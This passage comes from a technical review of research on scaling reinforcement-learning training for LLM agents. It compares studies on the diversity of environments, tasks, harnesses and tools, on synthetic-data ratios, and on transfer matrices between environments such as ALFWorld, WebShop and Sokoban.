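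The gains in software shrink quickly, from 4.4 points to 2.8 and then 0.9. That doesn't mean that a ninth repository would be worthless, since each step also halves the number of variants. If worlds $W$ and variants $V$ each have their own term, the software results fit closely with

$$L \approx 1.18\,W^{-0.44} + 1.36\,V^{-0.28} + 0.10.$$

This formula reproduces all four success rates to within about 0.3 points. It also predicts that trading variants for repositories once more, to reach 16 repositories with 4 variants each, would lower success to about 25%, while adding repositories and keeping eight variants of each would still help. Because the formula rests on only four results, the point at which the trade stops helping is a rough guess, but it suggests that the best pool of a given size has several repositories and several variants of each. At 4 worlds and 16 variants, He and colleagues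 estimate that doubling the worlds helps as much as tripling the variants.

The web and app results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar worlds. The web test uses the same five sites as the training pool, so a model trained on four sites had seen more of the test sites than a model trained on one. That probably explains some of the rise from 24.0% to 31.3%. The app test has a similar problem. It is meant to involve unseen apps, but AppWorld has only nine apps and the widest training pool used eight, so at most one could have been new to the model trained on that pool.

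The world exponent of 0.44 therefore depends heavily on software. A separate sweep from 1 to 11 repositories gave a similar exponent, 0.46, but 11 repositories is a small sample for predicting the value of the thousandth.

### Why extra tasks may need extra environments

He et al. also varied the number of environments and tasks together in mathematics. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. They conclude that if a developer writes many tasks for a small pool of environments, gains will level off early. A plausible reason is that the model learns the quirks of a few tool servers, and more problems on the same servers do little to correct this.

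To capture the effect, they add a term to the law:

$$I = -0.18\,(D_E D_T)^{-0.21},$$

where $D_E$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of environments and tasks. This term lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as either number grows. Adding tasks therefore reduces the loss through the ordinary task term but gives some of the gain back through $I$, and the amount given back is larger when environments are few. With the term, the law accounts for 98% of the variation in the results, up from 93%.

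The formula implies a milder effect than "almost no improvement". With the constants He and colleagues use elsewhere, the extra term cancels about a quarter of the gain from new tasks when there are 8 environments and about an eighth when there are 256. Reducing both the fixed pool, from 256 environments to 64, and the number of attempts lowered the task exponent only from 0.26 to 0.22. So a shortage of environments probably reduces the value of new tasks, but severe saturation may occur only in very small pools.

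### Synthetic environments and their cost

Developers can generate environments, tasks and attempts instead of collecting them. He and colleagues estimate a discount factor $\kappa$, the number of real units that one synthetic unit replaces. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, $\kappa$ was 0.71 for AWM environments, 0.54 for tasks from a generator called AutoPlay and 0.34 for attempts from a method called SWiRL.

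Too much synthetic data can also reduce success. He and colleagues define the collapse ratio as the ratio of synthetic to real data at which success, after peaking, has fallen 5% below the result with real data alone.

| Synthetic data | Ratio at peak success | Collapse ratio | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments (AWM) | 2.4 | 9.4 | $4.10 |
| Tasks (AutoPlay) | 1.1 | 3.4 | $0.18 |
| Attempts (SWiRL) | 0.4 | 1.4 | $0.02 |

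He and colleagues attribute the order to differences in outside checks. Running an environment's code exposes many of its errors at every step. A synthetic task has a weaker check, which is whether a grader can verify the answer. A synthetic attempt comes from the model itself and reinforces its existing habits. In support of this explanation, they found that as the synthetic share grew, generated attempts drifted away from real ones fastest and generated environments slowest.

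The peak is a more useful guide for developers than the collapse ratio. Adding synthetic environments beyond about 2.4 for each real one makes the agent worse, though it still outperforms an agent trained only on real environments until the ratio reaches about 8.5.

These figures come only from mathematics with Python, so they apply to new structures, not new worlds. The "real" data also appears to be partly synthetic, because the 256 real environments seem to be what remained of the 2,048 generated candidates, and the training problems come from a synthetic set. If so, the ratios compare one batch of generated material with another. It would be risky to conclude from them that a developer can safely generate nine artificial repositories for every real one.

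When a budget covers only generated data, He and colleagues recommend spending it on tasks rather than structures, because the two have similar exponents and an environment costs 23 times as much as a task. However, an exponent measures the return from doubling the number of environments or tasks, not from adding one. Doubling the study's 256 environments would cost about $1,050, while doubling its 10,240 tasks would cost about $1,840. The better purchase therefore depends on how many of each the developer already has and how much of the remaining loss each accounts for.

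They calculate that acquiring new worlds gives the best return until a world costs about $40. They think a repository with a working harness and grader plausibly costs more than that. The website clones that Kourabi and Patel describe cost far more, at about $20,000 each. But the largest training budget in the calculation was only about $400 of processor time, so the $40 threshold is a poor guide for a lab that spends millions.

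### The run with 500 environments

He and colleagues combined the exponents, discounts and costs into a rule for dividing a budget. When the budget grows 32-fold, the rule gives about 3.2 times as many environments, 2.5 times as many tasks, 1.6 times as many attempts per task and a model 2.5 times as large. They fitted the rule on smaller runs and tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model with 500 environments and 9,800 tasks. The predicted success rate was 51.7% and the measured rate was 51.3%. Putting almost the entire budget into repeated attempts gave 42.9%, but that approach also keeps the model small, so the gap does not come only from the choice of data.

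The 500 environments had only 384 distinct structures because the generator could vary four features, with 4, 4, 3 and 8 options ($4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 8 = 384$). He and colleagues made the other 116 environments by putting existing structures on different worlds. These are duplicates under the signature rule. It is also unclear how their worlds could differ, because the run was in mathematics with Python, which He and colleagues elsewhere treat as having a single world.

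Any generator with fixed features has a ceiling like this. Once it has produced every combination of those features, more computing cannot produce another structure until someone designs a new feature. New worlds have no such fixed limit, but someone has to find or build them.

How far the recipe extends to the largest models is unknown. He et al. measured the data exponents on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and their agents solved at most 26.1% of the software issues in the fixed-count test. A stronger model may already know many kinds of repository and gain less from another one. Or it may learn more from each new repository because it solves enough tasks to receive a useful reward. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities.

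### How other studies compare

Two other studies support the value of new repositories when the amount of training data is fixed. *CLI-Gym* (2026) describes training on 100 recorded attempts at command-line tasks, drawn from progressively more repositories. Performance improved with each increase. *POSEIDON* (2026) reports a similar experiment for scientific agents. It raised the share of available repositories from 20% to 100% while keeping the number of attempts, the average difficulty and the mix of task types fixed. Scores on four benchmarks trended upwards, with small dips. Neither result isolates the effect of new worlds as well as the fixed-count test does, because repositories can also differ in system configuration.

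The low exponent for content is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on generated apps, each with its own tools and database. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts rather than by reinforcement learning. In one comparison, they fixed the number of training examples and varied the number of starting databases per request, which changes only content by He and colleagues' definitions. One database per request worked best up to about 512 examples, two worked best between 512 and 4,096, and four worked best beyond that.

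The difference in training method may explain part of this conflict, but the choice of environment probably matters more. He and colleagues measured the content exponent with a Python tool server, which holds little data for an agent to search. In an app, much of an agent's task is finding the right record. New prices and calendars in an Airbnb clone could therefore help considerably more than an exponent of 0.07 suggests.

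Szot and colleagues also found that the best number of apps depends on the total number of tasks. For their 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best with 4,096 or more. They suggest that concentrating a few tasks on a few apps produces faster initial gains. He and colleagues ran their environment sweeps with about 2 million attempts each, so their preference for variety may not apply to a developer with a few hundred tasks.

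The scaling law that Szot and colleagues fitted predicted their largest runs with an average error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a law that used only the number of tasks. This supports the broader claim that the composition of a collection matters as well as its size. But we can't use the law to tell whether new worlds are worth more than new content, because it multiplies the number of apps, the number of databases and the amount of distracting data together, so doubling any of the three has the same predicted effect.

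More variety did not reliably help when agents had to interpret images. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 multimodal environments. As they trained agents on more types of environment with the same total compute, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. Training one model on a mixture of environments, rather than a separate model on each, lowered the average score from 48.4 to 43.2 when the environments used images, but only from 70.4 to 69.5 when text descriptions replaced the images. The domains in which He and colleagues measured their exponents mostly present information as text, so this problem may not have arisen there.

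## Varying the tools and the software around the model

Developers can add variety without building new environments by changing the harness that connects the model to its tools. They can reuse every existing task with a different prompt or a different way of trimming the history. New tools take more work because someone has to write functions that do something different and tasks that need them. Developers hope both kinds of variety will produce agents that can handle unfamiliar software, but agents may learn different skills from each.

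### One set of tasks, 243 harnesses

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks and environments fixed and varied only the harness. They divided it into five components and had a language model write two alternatives to each.

| Component | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | Same rules inside a description of a fictional product | Same rules inside a story |
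| Tool interface | Plain names, such as `execute_bash` | Related names, plus decoy tools that do nothing | Meaningless names, plus decoys |
| Observation | Raw output | Adds made-up server details | Adds XML-style tags with exit codes and timings |
| Context management | Keeps the whole history | Summarizes older turns and keeps the last five | Keeps the last three turns and moves the summary to a file |
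| Workflow | No set procedure | Plan first | Plan first, then check progress every three steps |

Five components with three versions each can be combined into $3^5 = 243$ harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that each version appears in six harnesses and every pair of versions from different components appears together in exactly two. Any two components have nine possible pairs of versions, so the number of harnesses in a balanced set must be a multiple of nine. A separate bound requires at least 11 harnesses, so 18 is the smallest possible number.

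The 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models trained on 13,500 tasks that involve working with files. Each task appeared under two harnesses in successive training steps, one drawn at random and the other chosen from those most similar to it. With GRPO, all eight attempts in a group used the same harness, so no attempt scored lower than the others merely because its harness was harder.

The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on separate tasks of the same kind, after GRPO training.

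| Harness in the test | Trained on the original harness only | Trained on 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 18 unseen combinations | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 49.6 |

The agent trained on one harness loses almost 12 points when tested on another of the 243. The agent trained on 18 loses only one point, and it scores almost as well as the first agent on the original harness. Variety helps much less with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is not among the 243. Training on 18 harnesses reduces the drop from the original harness only from 13.8 points to 10.0. Claude Code doesn't seem to be a worse harness for these tasks in general, since the untrained model scored 37.6 with it and 34.8 on the unseen combinations.

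The unseen harnesses test recombination of familiar parts, and they are fairly similar to the training harnesses. Every version of every component appeared in training, and so did every pair of versions. Eight of the 18 test harnesses differ from their closest training harness in one component, and the other ten differ in two.

Claude Code is a harder test, and the measured benefit of variety there depends heavily on the baseline. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.6 on three benchmarks with Claude Code after training on the original harness, and 37.2 after training on 18. But the original was the worst of the four single harnesses that Bai and colleagues tried. The model reached 36.1 after training on another, which combined a product-style prompt, renamed tools, server details, the most aggressive trimming of history and regular progress checks. Against that baseline, variety adds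 only 1.1 points on Claude Code, though it still adds 5.1 on the unseen combinations. Much of the apparent benefit of variety could therefore come from training on a more demanding harness.

More harnesses did not always help either. With the same training budget, the smaller model's score on unseen combinations rose from 37.3 with one harness to 48.8 with three and 52.8 with the chosen 18. A random set of 18 gave 47.9. Training on all 243 did worse than training on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. The scores average three evaluation runs, not repeated training runs, so gaps of two or three points may be noise, but the 11.5-point gain from one harness to three is much larger.

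### Harnesses that coding agents already use

Commercial developers mix harnesses too. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of attempts from harnesses such as OpenHands and OpenCode to supervised training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model to write tool calls in different formats, including JSON, XML and Python styles. The model's performance on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats, although the amount of data stayed the same.

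The tool-call format can matter a great deal. The same report tests how well models follow the formats of five coding products, and GLM-4.7 scores 100% on one product and 0% on another. An agent that fails because of the format may still understand the task.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, are more sceptical of mixing. They ran coding models through four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, with these success rates:

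| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned on OpenHands attempts | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Nex-N1, fine-tuned on attempts in many formats | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

SWE-Lego's 8.4% is mostly a format failure, because OpenCode could not parse most of its tool calls. Nex-N1 had broader training but still did badly on two harnesses, so Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that mixing formats is not enough. The original model's results weaken this conclusion. It keeps 28% of its best score on mini-swe-agent, close to Nex-N1's 31%, so that harness may be hard for this family of models.

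They attribute this to planning habits that a model learns from each harness, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. They fine-tuned another model on 576 successful Claude Code attempts that included plans. In tests without a separate planning step, its success rate rose by 10.0 points on Claude Code, 3.8 on mini-swe-agent and 1.6 on OpenCode. Most of the gain did not carry over to the other two harnesses.

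### Tools built from 30,000 APIs

For the AgentScaler family of models, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the tools themselves. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, they collected more than 30,000 APIs, which are functions that one program offers to others, and built environments from them.

1. They turned each API's parameters into vectors and linked APIs whose vectors were similar.
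2. A clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into more than 1,000 domains, and a language model checked the links within each.
3. They generated a database structure for each domain and rewrote its APIs as Python functions that read from or write to the database.
4. To make a task, they followed links from one tool to the next, ran that sequence of calls on the database and wrote a user request that required it.

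A model playing the user then talked to an agent. Fang and colleagues kept the conversations that left the database in the right state or, for tasks that only read data, those in which the agent made exactly the expected calls. They trained AgentScaler to imitate these conversations, without reinforcement learning.

The domains are distinct in that their tools take different kinds of input, but the tools may still behave the same way. For example, cancelling a hotel booking and cancelling a parcel delivery may require different parameters but make the same change to a status field.

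It is unclear how much of the tests was new to the agent. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58.8 to 70.2 in retail, from 58.0 to 60.0 for an airline and from 26.3 to 55.3 in telecoms. Fang and colleagues found that the databases and code they generated for domains of τ-bench, an earlier version covering retail and airlines, closely matched the official ones. This suggests that the generated environments are realistic, but also that the retail and airline tests may not measure how well the agent handles unfamiliar tools. Telecoms, where the gain was largest, is not in τ-bench, but it could easily be among the 1,000 domains.

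Fang and colleagues use the Chinese edition of ACEBench, a tool-calling benchmark, as their out-of-distribution test. The same model's score rose from 74.2 to 81.5. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 71.3 to 73.7, but fell from 80.3 to 75.2 in the benchmark's normal category. Testing in a new language is probably a weak substitute for testing with new tools. They also compared only their two training stages, not smaller and larger sets of domains, so the gains could come from more practice instead of more varied tools.

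### Tools cut out of coding problems

*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns programming exercises into tool-use tasks. A language model splits each exercise's solution into tools, and the agent has to solve the problem by calling them instead of writing the program. One exercise is to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. One tool returns the list's length and the target, another returns the number at a chosen position, and a third submits the answer. The agent has to search because it never sees the whole list.

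To check that an environment is solvable, a language model writes ten programs that use the environment's tools, and at least one program must pass every test. Du and colleagues then kept a task only if it needed 10 to 256 tool calls, its environment had at least four tools, and a 32-billion-parameter model failed it at least 75% of the time. That left 13,000 environments with more than 80,000 tasks. The average task has 6.5 tools and takes 44 steps.

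They held out 500 environments. After reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on these rose from 30.1% to 81.0%. Held-out environments can still closely resemble training ones, since two exercises about sorted lists may need nearly the same tools. The outside benchmarks differ more from the training environments. The model's score rose from 41.4 to 54.4 on τ-bench's retail tasks and from 66.8 to 80.8 on 50 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. Its average over six benchmarks, including two of pure reasoning, rose from 42.3 to 49.6.

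Imitating a stronger model's successful attempts in CodeGym raised that average to 47.9, so most of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning. Task quality also mattered, since reinforcement learning reached only 46.2 without the filters for length and difficulty. Du and colleagues attribute the transfer to better planning, which is consistent with their household example, where the trained agent lists the steps before acting. They didn't compare this with training on fewer kinds of tool, so although their results show that practice with unusual tools transfers, we don't know how much of the transfer depends on the variety of tools.

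Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *DIVE*. They trained one set of models on 12,000 examples while expanding the tools from one subject area to four. They trained another set with only search and browsing tools while increasing the data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples. Models trained with the more varied tools did better on outside benchmarks, even with a quarter of the data. But the new tools came with new subjects, such as medicine and biology, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

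### Four measures of tool diversity

The simplest measure counts distinct function signatures, each consisting of a tool's name and parameters. (The structural signature in He and colleagues' scaling study covers a whole environment.) *MidTool* (2026) counts only names and finds 2.6 million in its training data. Such counts include tools the agent may never need. In the synthetic apps of Szot and colleagues, even 1,024 tasks per app used a median of only 51% of each app's tools.

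A second way to measure tool diversity is to sort tools by what they do. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed duplicate tools from three existing datasets and labelled the rest as reading data, changing data or processing it. More than 75% of the tools in each dataset only read data. A collection can therefore cover weather, films and share prices while its tools all perform the same kind of action.

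The third measure looks at which tools occur together in solutions, and in what order. Chen and colleagues compared 48,000 attempts from their own collection with 48,000 that used only search and browsing:

| Measure | Search and browsing | Varied tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2 | 373 |
| Distinct sets of available tools | 1 | 46,398 |
| Distinct graphs of how calls depend on each other | 19,442 | 39,810 |
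| Classes of retrieval and processing patterns | 65 | 153 |

The varied collection is about twice as diverse or 46,000 times as diverse, depending on the measure. The second figure is nearly meaningless because random draws from 373 tools almost always produce a new set. Chen and colleagues also found that new sets drawn from the same finance tools soon stopped helping, while adding new types of tool continued to help. The number of distinct sets grew at a similar rate in both cases, so counting them could not have predicted the difference.

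The fourth measure compares what tools do to the state. Suppose that a shop has a tool `cancel_order(order_id)`, and that cancelling order 17 makes three changes: the order's status becomes "cancelled", a mug returns to stock and a refund appears. If $\Delta_f$ is the set of changes that tool $f$ makes, the overlap between two tools is

$$J(f,g) = \frac{|\Delta_f \cap \Delta_g|}{|\Delta_f \cup \Delta_g|}.$$

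If we copy the tool and name the copy `void_purchase(ref)`, there are two signatures, but both tools make the same three changes, so their overlap is $3/3 = 1$. A second shop might keep the name `cancel_order(order_id)` but give store credit instead of a refund. There is still only one signature, but the two shops' tools share two of four distinct changes, so their overlap is $2/4 = 0.5$. If we use this overlap as the similarity in the Vendi score, the renamed pair counts as one tool and the refund and store-credit pair counts as about 1.75.

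Renaming can affect the other measures too. MidTool assigns categories by looking for keywords in tool names, so a new name could move a tool to another category. Renaming also changes co-occurrence if the analyst matches tools by name rather than by function.

To compare state changes, the analyst needs the same starting data for both tools and a way to match fields that have different names. The measure is undefined for tools that only read data, such as the list lookup in CodeGym, so the analyst would have to compare the information those tools return. AgentScaler's tools would suit the measure well because tools in the same domain share a database.

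### What a harness-varied agent learns to ignore

The three tool interfaces in Bai and colleagues' study resemble the renamed cancellation tool. The names change and decoys appear, but the working tools do the same things. If $\phi$ translates old tool calls into new ones, then

$$P'(s' \mid s, \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a).$$

An agent that works out the translation can reuse everything it already knew. It can also ignore the story in the prompt and the server details around each output, because neither affects the result.

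Changes to context management and workflow require more of the agent. It has to keep track of its progress in some other way when the harness discards old turns, and it has to write a plan when the harness requires one. When a language model graded the agents' behaviour, the largest gains were in keeping track of state, following procedures and recovering from errors, while the gain in reading cluttered outputs was relatively small. The agents therefore probably learned more about working under awkward conditions than about ignoring noise.

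Handling new dynamics requires a different skill from either of these. Suppose a file editor has always saved each edit at once, and a new one holds edits until the agent calls `commit`. The old behaviour fails even if the agent translates the tool names correctly. The agent has to notice that the file has not changed, infer the rule and add a step. Harness variation might make this harder, since an agent that has learned to skip the text around an output could miss a line that reads "2 edits pending". None of the 18 unseen combinations includes such a case, because every tool keeps its function.

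CodeGym comes closer to training this skill. Its tools do different things in different environments, and Du and colleagues left worked examples out of the descriptions so that the agent had to learn from feedback. Researchers could test whether practice with changing interfaces prepares an agent for changing rules by giving the delayed-save editor to two agents, one trained on varied harnesses and the other on varied tools. They would then count how many attempts each agent needs before it starts to commit its edits.

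## Measuring similarity by what training on one environment does for another

The most direct way to measure transfer between environments is to train a model on one and test it on the others. Repeating this for each environment produces a transfer matrix, which can reveal groups of environments that their descriptions would not suggest.

### Building the matrix

For each environment $i$, researchers train a fresh copy of the same model on $i$ alone, then test it on every environment $j$. If $S_{ij}$ is the score after training and $B_j$ is the score before it, the transfer from $i$ to $j$ is

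$$T_{ij} = S_{ij} - B_j.$$

This example uses three made-up environments. In the first, the agent searches a hotel site for the cheapest room that meets a list of conditions. In the second, it uses the same hotel's database to decide refunds under a written policy. In the third, it searches a court archive for the judgment that meets a list of conditions. The untrained model scores 30%, 40% and 20% on them, in that order. The table shows how many percentage points these scores change after training on each environment.

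| Trained on | Tested on hotel search | Tested on hotel refunds | Tested on court archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel search | +40 | +2 | +36 |
| Hotel refunds | +2 | +35 | +1 |
| Court archive | +32 | +1 | +45 |

Practice in one hotel environment barely helps in the other, even though they share vocabulary and data and would seem similar if we compared their descriptions. Hotel search and the court archive look very different, but both reward an agent for narrowing a search and checking each result against the conditions.

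We can count functionally distinct environments by first dividing each transfer by the gain from training on the test environment itself, $T_{ij}/T_{jj}$. Training on hotel search produces 36/45, or 80%, of the court archive's direct gain, and training on the archive produces 32/40, also 80%, of hotel search's. If two environments count as one when training on each produces at least half of the other's direct gain, there are two distinct environments here. With a threshold of 90%, there are three. The Vendi score doesn't need a threshold, and it is about 2.3 when the similarity between two environments is the average of their ratios in the two directions.

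In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across six negotiation environments. Training on one game improved performance on others with a matching structure, while training on structurally isolated games did not improve performance on the others. For example, two players divide books, hats and balls worth points in one game, and two campers explain why they need food, water or firewood in another, but both games are about splitting several kinds of item. Hua and colleagues then used the matrix to choose the order in which to train one model on all six environments. That model averaged 0.627, slightly above the 0.619 that six specialist models averaged on their own environments.

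A full matrix for $n$ environments takes $n$ training runs and $n(n+1)$ tests, including those of the untrained model. Adding one more environment later takes one run and $2(n+1)$ tests. Training usually takes much more compute than testing. In the study of four environments described next, each run used 150 steps of 16 tasks with eight attempts each, or 19,200 attempts. At that rate, DeepSeek's 1,827 synthesized environments would need about 35 million attempts, not counting repeat runs to average out chance. To save compute, some researchers instead use gradient alignment, which compares how different environments change the model's weights.

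### Four environments that mostly harm each other

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked which environments a developer should train on when nobody knows where the agent will work. They used four:

- ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks
- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target on a grid
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with actions much like ALFWorld's

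They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and ran every experiment three times. The model almost never solved SciWorld tasks at first, so the main comparison starts from a version already trained to imitate successful attempts. The table gives the changes from that version's scores.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
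| WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

In all 12 cases, training on one environment lowered performance on another. When Liu and colleagues write that one environment generalizes better than another, they mean that training on it does less harm elsewhere. By the counting rule above, the four environments are distinct, because training on one produces none of the gain that comes from training directly on another.

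They looked for properties that might explain the size of the losses and settled on two. *State information richness* is how much the agent has to read at each step, measured as the average number of characters in a state. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to put together a long chain of actions, measured as the average length of an attempt, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps. Both averages come from 128 attempts per environment by the warmed-up model.

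| Trained on | Characters per state | Average steps | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The two environments that do the least harm are fairly high on both measures, while WebShop is low on planning complexity and ALFWorld is low on richness. Liu and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation but give no coefficients. The rankings in the table give a correlation with robustness of 0.4 for richness and 0.6 for planning complexity. With only four environments, these correlations are very weak evidence, since even a perfect match between two rankings would happen by chance one time in 24. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

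The planning measure also reflects failure rate much more than horizon, because each failure counts as 50 steps. Ranking the four environments by average steps gives the same order as ranking them by starting failure rate, which runs from 86% in Sokoban to 62% in WebShop. If the model succeeded as often in the 128 attempts as in the main tests, its successful attempts took only about 7 steps in Sokoban and about 13 in ALFWorld. Sokoban training also stopped each attempt after 15 steps, compared with 50 in ALFWorld. So Sokoban, which has the highest "planning complexity", probably had one of the shortest horizons.

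Realism and surface similarity did not predict the losses. SciWorld most resembles ALFWorld, but a model trained on ALFWorld scored 10.0% on it, while a model trained on the abstract grids of Sokoban scored 13.0%. The ALFWorld model had improved far more on its own environment and so had probably changed more, which could explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training on Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The Sokoban model's average loss on other environments was then 4.7 points, still smaller than the ALFWorld model's 6.7. But its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld model's 10.0%.

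### Adding irrelevant detail

Richness is easier to manipulate than planning complexity, so Liu and colleagues tested it experimentally by adding text irrelevant to the task. They added objects such as a rusty pan to ALFWorld rooms, advertisements and unsuitable products to WebShop pages, and rubble outside the walls to Sokoban descriptions. The actions, rules and rewards stayed the same.

Of 15 scores on unseen environments, 11 rose, three fell and one did not change. The warmed-up model's largest gain was on ALFWorld after WebShop training, where it scored 25.8% with the extra detail and 17.0% without it. That 25.8% was the only one of the 15 scores above the starting model's, so the extra detail mostly reduced the losses caused by training. Combined scores on unseen environments rose by between 6% and 33%. Liu and colleagues report increases of up to 43%, but their figures for the model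 without the imitation stage are higher than their formula gives.

This benefit is larger than He and colleagues' low exponent for content variation would suggest, and the change takes almost no effort to make. The reason for the benefit is less clear, because the added text made states longer and also made them vary from one attempt to the next. An agent might benefit from having to ignore unpredictable text even if there were little of it. Adding the same block of filler to every state would help separate the effect of length from the effect of unpredictability.

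### The effect of a warm-up

Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment on an earlier version of the model that had not gone through the imitation stage. It had received only 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, which raised its WebShop score from near zero to 34.4%. Training this version on ALFWorld cut that score by 19.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the version that had gone through the imitation stage.

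The warm-up data included WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld but not Sokoban, and the warm-up had the opposite effect on Sokoban. Training on ALFWorld raised the earlier version's Sokoban score by 1.5 points but lowered the warmed-up version's by 4.3. Warming a model up on some environments therefore seems to protect its skill in those environments but make later training more likely to weaken its other skills.

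Other training choices can matter even more. ALFWorld training lowered the warmed-up model's WebShop score to 30.5% when the model reasoned in writing before acting, and to 1.0% when Liu and colleagues stopped it from doing so. A transfer matrix therefore depends on the model and the training method as well as the environments.

### Five environments and two sizes of model

A second study, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found much more positive transfer. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters using WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft recipes) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world).

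Within an environment, skills carried over well between easy and hard tasks. Xi and colleagues grouped each environment's tasks by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training on hard tasks often helped more. The smaller model scored 93.8% on all of ALFWorld after training on the hard tasks and 85.1% after training on the easy ones. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones second, but that order gave the best overall score in only five of ten comparisons.

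Transfer between environments was far smaller. These are the changes for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

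The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere. To explain the extreme results, Xi and colleagues read individual attempts at the tasks. The untrained model tended to paste a whole shopping request into WebShop's search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model trained on it came to depend on this list and struggled in WebShop without it.

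The BabyAI explanation doesn't easily account for the smaller model's result. The smaller model trained with the same list of actions, but its WebShop score rose by 13.1 points, while the larger model's fell by 18.3. Six of the 20 transfers between different environments changed sign with model size. *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, a version of the paper for the machine learning conference ICML, calls transfer to unseen environments "unstable", which seems more accurate than "weaker", the word used in the earlier abstract.

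The two studies also found opposite effects between environments they share. Training on ALFWorld lowered WebShop scores by 7.8 and 19.2 points for Liu and colleagues' two starting models, but raised them by 5.7 and 6.6 points for Xi and colleagues' two. One likely reason is that Llama had only just learned to use WebShop when the ALFWorld training began, and recently learned skills may be easy to lose. If so, some of the apparent conflict between environments is ordinary forgetting.

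### Training in sequence or on a mixture

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model on two environments in sequence, testing all 20 ordered pairs, which a matrix of single-environment runs does not cover. In the best cases, the model kept what it had learned. After WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.3% on WebShop, almost the same as before the second stage, and 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly better than a model trained only on TextCraft. Other pairs did worse. Training on SearchQA after TextCraft cut the TextCraft score from 80.9% to 71.6%, and a model trained on ALFWorld before BabyAI reached only 75.6% on BabyAI, compared with 88.8% for direct training.

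Training order also affected scores on environments outside the pair. A model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6% on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0%. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI is a good first stage because its feedback is detailed, and that SearchQA is better as a second stage because it is strict.

They then compared training on the five environments one after another with training on a random mixture of all five. Both approaches reached similar final scores, and the order of the environments made little difference. The exceptions were ALFWorld and SearchQA, where long sequences caused some forgetting. These two environments also gained the least from training on the others. The researchers tried only a few of the 120 possible orders, so the safest conclusion is that mixing does about as well and avoids having to choose an order.

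### Evidence on horizon and dynamics

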